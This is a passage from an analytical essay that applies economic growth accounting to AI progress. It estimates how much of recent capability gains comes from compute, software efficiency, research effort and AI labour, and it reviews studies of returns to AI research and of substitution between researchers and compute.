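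A pause also leaves the company with all its chips. Researchers can use them for smaller models and other experiments, so a pause tests how soon a training run affects releases but is weak evidence of how soon new money does. Given the durations for GPT-4 and Grok 3, OpenAI's September pause should affect releases from about November 2026 to the following spring. If later models are delayed by the length of the pause and then improve at the old rate, training runs were the bottleneck. If the company quickly returns to its old trend line, research must have kept producing improvements during the pause. Drawing either conclusion requires knowing when training stopped and restarted, because a company that pauses for safety reasons may also hold back finished models.

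## How can growth in capability be divided among its causes?

Even when we know how fast inputs grew and how long they took to reach released models, we still have to estimate how much of the rise in capability they caused. Economists face the same problem with the output of countries, and they handle it with growth accounting, which the American economist Robert Solow set out in 1957. They estimate how much the growth of each input should have added to output and attribute the rest to higher productivity.

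### Growth accounting for a country

An economy produces its output with labour and with capital, such as machines, buildings and software. A growth account splits the growth of output like this:

output growth = capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth + residual

The capital and labor shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Economists weight the growth of each input by its share because, in a competitive market, firms pay for an input roughly what it adds to output. The residual, or growth in total factor productivity, is the part of output growth that larger inputs do not explain.

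The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) publishes an account of this kind. The table shows average yearly growth in percent and how much each source contributed to it.

| | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| From capital | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| From labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Residual | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The economy grew faster after 2021 although the residual shrank a little. Labour contributed twice as much to growth as before, which more than explains the speed-up. AI progress could likewise have sped up because inputs grew faster, with no change in what each unit of input yields.

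Because the residual comes from a subtraction, every error in measuring inputs or output ends up in it. BEA suspects that the productivity growth it finds in real estate partly reflects a mismatch between the prices it uses for housing services and for buildings. It also finds falling productivity in construction, and economists disagree about whether that decline is real. Better measurement of inputs can even reverse the conclusion. Solow's work had encouraged the view that new technology produced most US growth, but economists who later measured capital and labour in more detail credited most of it to inputs, especially capital.

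### Two accounts for AI

For AI, the calculation needs two steps, because research does not raise capability directly. Researchers produce better methods, and companies combine those methods with training compute to produce better models. In the first step, the yearly gain on the capability index depends on the growth of training compute and of software efficiency:

index gain = k × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

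Growth here means the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so fourfold growth counts as 1.39 and threefold growth as 1.10. Nobody observes software efficiency directly. Analysts therefore rearrange the equation and calculate it as a residual:

growth of software efficiency = index gain ÷ k − growth of training compute

The second step explains software efficiency by research. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiments and AI labour into one measure of research effort:

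growth of software efficiency = r × growth of research effort

growth of research effort = s₁ × growth of researchers + s₂ × growth of research compute for experiments + s₃ × growth of AI labour

Here r stands for the returns to research, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of research spending that go to each input. The shares serve as weights for the same reason as in the national accounts. A company that wants the most research for its money moves spending between inputs until an extra dollar brings the same benefit everywhere. An input's share is then the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by one percent. If companies misjudge these benefits, the shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth.

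Cunningham and colleagues use rough numbers for the second step. They cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and they assume that researchers and research compute both tripled. Under that assumption, research effort also tripled, whatever the shares of the two inputs. They found no public data on how much the companies spend on AI labour, so they left its growth out of the calculation, although they expect it has recently become large.

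The formula for the second step also holds only while software progresses at a steady rate. When a company suddenly expands its research, efficiency improves only after a delay, so dividing one growth rate by the other understates the returns at first. The calculation is therefore least reliable for periods of acceleration.

### Estimates of software progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate. It fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models released since 2012 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. After a later update of the data, the 95 percent interval for that gain ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The study covered only pretraining and measured performance by how well models predict text, so it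 provides little evidence about the reasoning models that have set the records since 2024.

Ho and colleagues used capability scores from their benchmark scale instead. They used the values of k from the three Llama families to remove the effect of compute from the scores of record-setting models and tracked what was left over time. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, but it depends heavily on the family:

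| Family used to measure k | k, on the study's own scale | Software progress, yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | ×5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | ×4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | ×20 |

A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and software explains more. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. With the statistical uncertainty within each family included, the range runs from no progress to a 50-fold gain a year.

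Other analysts choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them, rather than build a full statistical model. When few models qualify, this can produce absurd rates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the same general method to study how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached.

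Ho finds comparisons between individual models more believable. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. His best guess is tenfold a year because he adds an allowance for post-training, for which there is little public data.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. When the analysis was restricted to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and the falling price of hardware was divided out, about a threefold gain a year remained. This agrees with the 2024 estimate, but it measures the cost of running a model, not of training one. A company can train a small model on a large one's answers, which makes the old level of performance cheaper to run but doesn't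 show that the next large model will need less compute to train.

Even the division between compute and software depends on the method. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites an Epoch AI calculation that used Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. In that calculation, software accounted for 5 to 40 percent of the gains in text prediction, but only 5 to 15 percent after the Transformer was introduced. Ho does not consider that drop robust.

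### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates of training efficiency assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM, which cast doubt on this, comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They removed one modern improvement at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times, which means that many of the improvements overlap.

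This is far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and when Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to 2023 training budgets, they calculated a 352-fold gain from switching to the Transformer. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances a model's size with the amount of its training data, contributed a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of the total.

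So companies may have kept benefiting from two old discoveries by training larger models. How much progress an analyst finds then depends on which model is used for comparison. If a company trains ever larger models of one unchanged modern design, their efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula. Analysts usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. In their formula, capability instead equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, capability is 10,000, and better methods add nothing because the company lacks the compute to use them. If T then rises to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold to 1 million. An analyst using the usual formula would divide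 capability by compute to calculate A, see it rise from 100 to 1,000, and report a tenfold improvement in methods, even though the methods had not changed.

Researchers disagree about how common such gains are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the scaling exponents (how fast a model improves as it and its training data grow) had changed over time, and judged the effect negligible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts the finding of Gundlach and colleagues and treats such gains as a rise in the exponent, so the saving grows with compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious, since they trained models of at most 29 million parameters and acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

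Gains of this kind raise the residual in every year that compute grows. They do not explain why it rose *faster* after 2024, because steady growth in compute produces a steady gain from an old method. For the residual to rise faster, either compute had to grow faster, which the record of the largest training runs does not show, or companies had to adopt a new method that scales better than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is a candidate, but the experiments include no methods later than 2023.

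### What "algorithmic progress" covers

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that "algorithmic progress" covers five different things. The first is changes to the learning method itself, such as new model designs. He estimates that these, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have brought at most a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. The second is changes that let models handle much longer texts, and he does not know how to express their value as saved compute. The third is tuning software to particular chips, which can help only until a chip reaches its peak speed. The fourth is better data. The fifth is new abilities, such as reasoning at length or using images and tools, which an efficiency figure does not capture well.

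The tuning work can be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and use falls to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60. An insider may count this as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, while an outsider who assumes a constant 60 percent has already counted it as more compute. Multiplying the two estimates makes effective compute 1.5 times too high. Byrnes suspects that something like this is behind Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that better methods make training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, training would become about 16,000 times as efficient in seven years. Byrnes admits that he has no experience in training language models, and Amodei's figure may describe only recent years.

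Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold fall. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed sixfold, better learning methods fivefold, tuning 2.5-fold and better data eightfold. The three factors other than hardware multiply to a hundredfold gain, or a little under twofold a year, and data is the largest. He chose the guesses to fit the total, and the cost of matching a 2019 model may be weak evidence about progress in the most capable models. But the breakdown shows that a single figure for software progress can combine inputs, such as data that a company bought, with discoveries, such as a better model design.

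### The faster rise since 2024 as a worked example

The index rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Suppose that, in the earlier period, training compute grew fourfold and software efficiency threefold a year, so effective compute grew 12-fold. Then k, the number of points gained per unit increase in the natural log of effective compute, was 8.3 ÷ ln 12, or about 3.3. If k has not changed, gaining 15.5 points a year takes about 104-fold growth in effective compute. Training compute grew only four- to fivefold a year, so software efficiency would have had to grow 21- to 26-fold.

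The result depends strongly on k. The table repeats the calculation for the other two values that studies have used, with training compute growing fourfold in both periods. The last column instead uses the slower growth after GPT-4, when the training compute of record-setting models rose at most about 1.6-fold a year.

| k | Software progress before April 2024 | Software progress after | Software progress after, if compute grew only 1.6-fold |
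|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | ×3.0 | ×26 | ×65 |
| 4 | ×2.0 | ×12 | ×30 |
| 6.5 | ×0.9 | ×2.7 | ×7 |

The bottom row cannot be right as it stands, because it implies that software got worse before 2024. Either 6.5 is too high, which was already a concern because it comes from comparing different models, or the record-setting models of those years used less compute than the trend implies. The middle row agrees fairly well with the separate figures of Ho and colleagues. On their scale, capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. With their average k of 0.168, this means effective compute grew eightfold a year before that date and 60-fold a year afterwards, compared with eightfold and 48-fold in the middle row.

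All three rows require much faster software progress after April 2024. Ho's estimates don't rule this out, since 12-fold is close to his best guess and 26-fold is within his interval. They hardly confirm it either, because an interval from twofold to 50-fold fits almost any answer. A more useful test is whether known discoveries add up to such a jump. The first reasoning models may have brought a tenfold gain in efficiency. Spread over the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025, that would multiply the yearly rate by four and raise the middle row from twofold to eightfold. But the jump between the trend lines of non-reasoning and reasoning models was much smaller. At a k of 4, it corresponds to a gain of about 3.2-fold, which would raise the yearly rate only to fourfold. Both figures are below 12-fold, so something besides this one discovery must have kept improving.

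The other possibility is that k rose. If effective compute still grew 12-fold a year, k would have had to rise from 3.3 to 6.2, so that the same increase in effective compute brought almost twice as many points. Reinforcement learning could have this effect, but there is no direct evidence because the Llama families contain no reasoning models. Among ordinary models, the newest family had the lowest k.

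A rise in k and a burst of software progress both raise scores for the same compute, so a record of the best models isn't enough to tell them apart. One way to do so is to train an older and a newer recipe at several sizes each. If k has risen, the gap between a small and a large model should be wider with a 2026 recipe than with a 2023 one. If only software efficiency has risen, both models should gain the same number of points from the newer recipe.

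Under either reading, steady growth in training compute does not explain the change, so the second step has to explain it. Suppose research effort tripled each year while software efficiency doubled, as in the middle row. If returns to research stayed the same, 12-fold software progress in a year would require research effort to grow about 50-fold. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew roughly 1.6-fold in 2025, and no published figure for staff growth comes near 50-fold. On these numbers, most of the speed-up remains in the residual, as an apparent rise in returns to research.

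### What spoils the residual

A large residual is good evidence of better research only if little else contributes to it. The calculation turns index points into multiples, so small errors in the index have a large effect on the result. At a k of 4, each extra index point a year raises the estimate of software progress by 28 percent.

Compute, staff, data spending and calendar time have all increased together since 2012, so a statistical model has little basis for separating their effects. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the statistical model can attribute gains from better methods to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has worked with METR, argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than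 the study found, an objection Ho described as potentially devastating. Measuring k within a single family of models avoids the problem, but only for the few developers that publish such families.

**Uncounted spending.** National accounts have a version of this problem. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) gives an example. If a company spends $100 million on a factory, statisticians record an investment. If it spends $100 million on developing an AI model and retraining its staff to use it, they record much of the money as an operating cost. That investment is missing from the measured inputs, so its results later look like a gain in productivity. AI companies' spending on training data has the same effect. Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, according to Epoch AI. If such purchases began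 to grow faster in 2024, the first account would show faster software progress. No public data series shows whether they did.

Post-training compute causes a similar error when an analyst knows only the size of the pretraining run. In the earlier example, where a company moved half of its training compute to reinforcement learning, the analyst would credit software with an extra twofold gain that year. Models trained on the output of larger models add to the problem, because the usual calculation leaves out the compute that trained the larger model. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent as much training compute.

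**Training towards the benchmarks.** Suppose training on tasks like those in the tests added 2 of the 15.5 points a year after 2024 and nothing before. The estimate of software progress in the middle row of the table would then fall from 12-fold to about sevenfold. Only an increase in such training affects the speed-up, because a constant amount would raise both periods equally. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models carry some of their skill over to other tasks.

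Most of these errors inflate the estimate of software progress. They inflate the estimated *speed-up* only if the unmeasured inputs began to grow faster around 2024. Reinforcement learning compute certainly did. Data and benchmark training plausibly did too, but this is undocumented.

### Is AI labour an input or a gain in productivity?

An analyst can count AI labour either as a research input, as Cunningham and colleagues do, or as higher productivity among human researchers. Two analyses can therefore divide the same growth differently without either making a measurement error.

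Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two-thirds on experiments. Staff and experiments each triple every year, and so does software efficiency. Then the company starts using AI agents heavily. Over the next year, the agents take up an average of a tenth of the budget, and the compute they use grows a hundredfold, while staff and experiments still triple. If returns to research stay the same, software efficiency grows about 4.3-fold that year.

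| | AI labour counted as an input | AI labour left out |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research effort | ×4.3 | ×3 |
| Growth of software efficiency | ×4.3 | ×4.3 |
| Returns to research (r) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Both columns describe the same facts. In the left column, the company progressed faster because it put more into research, and returns stayed the same. In the right column, its inputs grew at the old rate and returns rose by a third. Anyone who claims that returns to AI research have risen, or that they have not, needs to state whether they counted the agents' work as a research input.

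Counting all research compute as a single total also hides how much of it AI agents use. If a company runs agents on chips that would otherwise have run experiments, the total does not change, just as the surge in reinforcement learning compute did not show in total training compute. Adding AI labour to that total as a separate input counts the same chips twice. The agents' share of the budget is also uncertain, since it is larger if the company values their work at the price customers pay than at the cost of running the chips.

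Counting the agents' compute leaves out the quality of the model that runs on it. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying inference compute by a measure of capability. Older estimates suggest that one extra index point is equivalent to giving the agents 16 to 35 percent more compute. If the index rises 15.5 points a year, the same chips would supply 10 to 100 times as much AI labour after one year. In the example above, where agents take a tenth of the budget, this would raise research effort by another 26 to 59 percent. These figures combine two studies that used different tasks and earlier models, so they indicate only the rough size of the effect.

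National accounting has no ready-made rule for dividing growth in AI capability among its causes. Sytsma notes that AI blurs the line between capital and labour, because a firm's AI system is capital but may also make workers more skilled, which statisticians record as better labour. In his figures for the United States, investment in equipment, software and other capital per hour worked contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the 2010s and 0.9 points since 2023, while the residual, the growth not attributed to capital or labour, rose only modestly.

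The most informative account of AI research would separate three causes of growth. The first is the compute a company buys for its agents, which depends on outside money. The second is improvement in the agents, which comes from earlier research and so can continue for a while after spending levels off. The third is whatever growth remains, which reflects a change in what people and machines achieve with the same resources. Separating the three requires figures for a company's yearly spending on agents, experiments and staff, which none of the leading laboratories publishes.

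## Are returns to AI research rising or falling?

In the growth account, most of the speed-up since 2024 is left over as an apparent rise in returns to research. But faster software progress doesn't by itself mean that returns have risen. Suppose a company's software efficiency used to double every year and now triples. If the company also has ten times as many researchers and runs ten times as many experiments, each researcher and experiment contributes less than before.

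"Returns" can mean two things. *Research productivity* is the progress that each unit of research effort yields in a year. The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Research productivity falls year after year in most technologies that economists have studied, but it can fall while r stays the same.

### Steady progress from growing effort

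The standard example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of progress stayed about the same, so productivity fell to about an eighteenth. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on the first version of the study, gives the decline as about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in a range of industries, products and firms. Technologies kept improving exponentially because companies and governments expanded research fast enough to make up for falling productivity.

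*Must-Read*, a comment on the study by the American research organisation Equitable Growth, questions measuring progress in doublings. After about 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times the original density. According to the comment, it is odd to expect the same number of researchers to achieve that as achieved earlier doublings. For AI software, a doubling is a reasonable unit, because each doubling of effective compute adds roughly the same number of points to the capability index. But anyone who measures progress differently may reach a different conclusion about research productivity.

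### The idea production equation

Economists describe how research produces progress with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a study from Epoch AI, write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. On the right, I is the research input and θ is a constant.

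The parameter λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41 percent, because teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" for this reason. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort brings half as much proportional progress once software is twice as efficient.

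When software improves at a steady rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. The extra effort then exactly offsets the growing difficulty:

λ × growth of I = β × growth of A

Rearranging gives the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β = growth of A ÷ growth of I

If research input grows fourfold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.8. r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, so doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient.

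The table compares that company with two others whose software improves faster. All three have settled into a steady rate of progress.

| Case | Research effort, yearly | Software efficiency, yearly | r | Research productivity, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | ×4 | ×3 | 0.8 | Falls to a quarter |
| Faster growth of effort | ×8 | ×5.2 | 0.8 | Falls to an eighth |
| Higher returns | ×4 | ×5.2 | 1.2 | Falls to a quarter |

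The last two companies improve their software equally fast, but only one has higher returns to research. Research productivity falls at all three because effort keeps growing while the rate of progress stays constant.

Moore's law is an extreme case of high returns alongside steeply falling research productivity. Productivity fell 6.8 percent a year, or 18-fold in a little over 40 years. In that time, chip density doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density, an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite similar estimates for hardware, from about 5 for recent AI chips to about 7 over a longer period. They think these may be too high because manufacturers also cut costs through experience and larger production runs.

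Data from a period of steady growth can be used to estimate r, but not λ and β separately. A λ of 0.8 with a β of 1 gives the same r as a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.5, but if a laboratory suddenly doubled its research effort, progress would speed up by 74 percent in the first case and 32 percent in the second. Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy have this problem because research input and productivity rose so closely together between 1948 and 2014. Erdil and colleagues calculate that these 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The data also provide only weak evidence that this measure of research affected productivity at all.

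### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For the chess engine Stockfish, they converted gains in playing strength into saved computing time and measured research input by the number of batches of test games its developers ran each day. For the other four, they measured research input by the number of people who wrote research papers on the subject.

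| Field | Measured progress | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice data needed halved every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
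| Stockfish | Efficiency grew 55% a year, 2013–2024 | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 |

The ranges in the first four rows are 90 percent intervals. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, which they used to narrow a deliberately wide starting range for r, 0.03 to 37.5. One average rate is not enough to test whether the equation fits the field.

Stockfish has far better data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency, but simply dividing the growth rates can still give a badly wrong estimate. Research input grew 23 percent a year and efficiency 55 percent, which suggests an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. The division is accurate when both series grow exponentially, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

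Forecasters have nevertheless used these numbers for AI as a whole. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as its default value for software, based on this study, but allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in β.

None of the five estimates is for language models. Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate because that field also uses deep learning. They report that an unpublished preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found an r at least as high for language models. They then raise r by up to a factor of two, because improvements after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training, and Anthropic had informally estimated that the two contribute about equally. They allow up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess for r becomes 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

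The first adjustment is sound only if research effort on post-training grew no faster than the effort already counted. If companies expanded post-training research from a small base, part of the extra progress came from the added effort, and r should rise by less than a factor of two.

Eth and Davidson also lower their estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for a case in which computing power stops growing. Past researchers may have found new methods easily because each increase in compute let them work at a scale nobody had tried before. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep working at the same scale, where they have already found the easy ideas.

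### People, compute or both

Whether r is above or below 1 can depend on which research input is used. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses rough annual growth rates for a leading laboratory: about 3.7-fold for compute, 2.3-fold for staff and threefold for software efficiency. The first two rows below show software growth divided by the growth of each input. The third combines the inputs, weighting compute two-thirds and staff one-third, as the essay does.

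| Research input | Growth of input, yearly | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | ×2.3 | 1.3 |
| Compute only | ×3.7 | 0.85 |
| Both | ×3.2 | 0.95 |

The first row attributes to researchers everything that more compute made possible. The computer vision figure of 1.4 has the same flaw, because it measures research effort by the number of authors and leaves out the compute they used. If compute for vision experiments had grown fourfold a year and made up half of research effort, r would drop to about 0.9.

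In the third row, adding staff without adding compute raises research effort by only a third as much as adding both, so the returns to staff alone are about 0.3. The essay accordingly finds that compute bottlenecks cut effective returns to about a third of their previous level, which is below 1. This matters for AI labour because a company can expand it without buying more chips for experiments.

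Estimates of r also depend on who counts as part of the research field. Erdil and colleagues note that an analyst could count only the people who work on the best chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, which makes r look lower. Even for the leading AI laboratories alone, estimates of staff growth range from doubling to tripling each year, which puts r anywhere from 1.6 to 1.0 if software efficiency triples each year. Counting only those laboratories also leaves out published research elsewhere that gave them ideas.

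Even a correct headcount treats new researchers as equal to existing ones. If a laboratory hires the best people first, the next thousand add less than the first thousand, and the estimate of r is lower than it would be if the count were adjusted for skill.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The third row of the table fixes the weights of staff and compute at one-third and two-thirds, which assumes that a company can make up for missing compute with more researchers, but only up to a point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily companies can replace one with the other. If σ is 1 and researchers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 10 percent more compute per researcher, and spending shares stay constant. The two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1, because companies switch more, and complements if it is below 1, because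 they switch less. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute produces no more research.

The value of σ matters most when one input grows much faster than the other. If compute has an initial weight of two-thirds and research labour grows a hundredfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, research effort rises about 20-fold at a σ of 2.58, 4.6-fold at a σ of 1 and not at all at a σ of 0. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a σ of 1, as does *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which examines how scientists and compute combine across research in general.

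Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated headcount, wages, research compute and the rental price of chips. They then tested how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

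The baseline calculation gave a σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff, of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. Firms behave this way when one input can replace the other.

The alternative calculation counts the experiments that researchers can run near the size of the leading models. If a company's research compute and its largest model both grow tenfold, its researchers can still run only the same number of these experiments. The cost of each one has risen faster than wages, but companies have still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that their researchers could not do without them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

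Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with other samples and methods:

| Version | σ for researchers and compute | σ for researchers and frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

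The estimates in the second column are consistent with strong complements throughout. Those in the first column are less stable. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but with a different calculation of compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The baseline finding that compute and researchers are substitutes therefore depends partly on how one prices a FLOP.

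A more serious weakness of both columns is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train released models. A different constant fraction would give the same estimate, but a fraction that changed over time would not. In the second calculation, the assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this result could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown for OpenAI suggests that in 2024 experiments and other development work used far more compute than final training runs. If that gap was recent, the number of experiments per researcher changed a great deal during the period.

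Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the result. Instead, the result changed completely.

The dispute is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They also expect plentiful AI labour to find bugs before a run begins, stop failing runs early and choose experiments more carefully. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Work on prompting and fine-tuning needs little compute.

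In Whitfill and Wu's second model, cheaper training doesn't help in this way, because a company uses the efficiency gain to make its leading model more capable. An experiment at the new frontier then costs as much as one at the old frontier did. Small experiments avoid this problem only if their results hold at large scale, which they may not. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, was much smaller in the smallest runs, so a laboratory that tested only at that size would have underestimated it.

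*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the tasks that make up AI research as complements, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. It leaves a full account of compute's role to later research. The evidence so far therefore does not support a single value of σ, and historical data may never be enough to determine it, because the price of compute fell while model size grew almost every year.

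### Have returns risen since 2024?

None of these estimates can show a change in returns since 2024. The data for computer vision end in 2022, and those for Stockfish and the four companies end in 2024. The studies also fit a single r or σ to the whole period, so adding newer data would not reveal a change unless someone fitted the periods separately. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that the usual measures of software progress assume a constant rate and do not cleanly capture a speed-up like the one from reasoning models.

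The growth account gives an indirect answer. In its middle case, software efficiency doubled each year before April 2024 and grew 12-fold a year afterwards. If research effort tripled every year in both periods, the returns to research, r, rose from about 0.6 to 2.3. That would be a large improvement, but the tripling is a rough assumption. Software growth is also calculated as whatever the counted inputs don't explain, so it may include the effects of inputs that weren't counted.

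A surge in research effort could also speed up software progress for a while with no change in r. Going from doubling to 12-fold growth means progressing about 3.6 times as fast. That would take a sudden jump in research effort to five times its trend level if λ is 0.8, or to about 24 times if λ is 0.4, as Erdil and colleagues estimate for Stockfish. Sales of AI chips rose sixfold in 2023, but the installed stock that researchers could use probably grew more slowly. The boost would also fade as the remaining ideas got harder to find, whereas the index kept rising at its faster pace until June 2026.

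Stockfish's leap in 2020 raised measured productivity sharply for a short time, and Erdil and colleagues treated it as a rare lucky find within an otherwise steady process. Reasoning models could also be such a find, in which case r may not have changed. This becomes less plausible the longer scores keep rising at the faster rate without faster growth in research effort. OpenAI's research and development compute appears to have grown only two- to threefold in 2025, which is some evidence for a lasting improvement, though it covers one company and one year.

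A clear answer needs a laboratory's own figures from before and after 2024. METR describes its calibration of the link between research and progress as "very loose" and asks the laboratories to publish more. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* instead proposes trials inside the laboratories. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to research teams and compare how much each team improves the software. In ordinary records, teams with more compute also tend to have more skilled staff and more promising projects, and random assignment would separate the effect of compute from those advantages.

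## What do cheap models close to the frontier show?

Nobody outside the laboratories can run trials like that. The closest substitute is a natural experiment, in which circumstances change an input that researchers could not change themselves. Chinese developers have less money than the leading American developers and limited access to Nvidia's best chips, yet some of their models have come close to the strongest American models with a fraction of the training compute. If a unit of compute now produces far more capability than it used to, we should see it in these models.

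### What DeepSeek spent on V3 and R1

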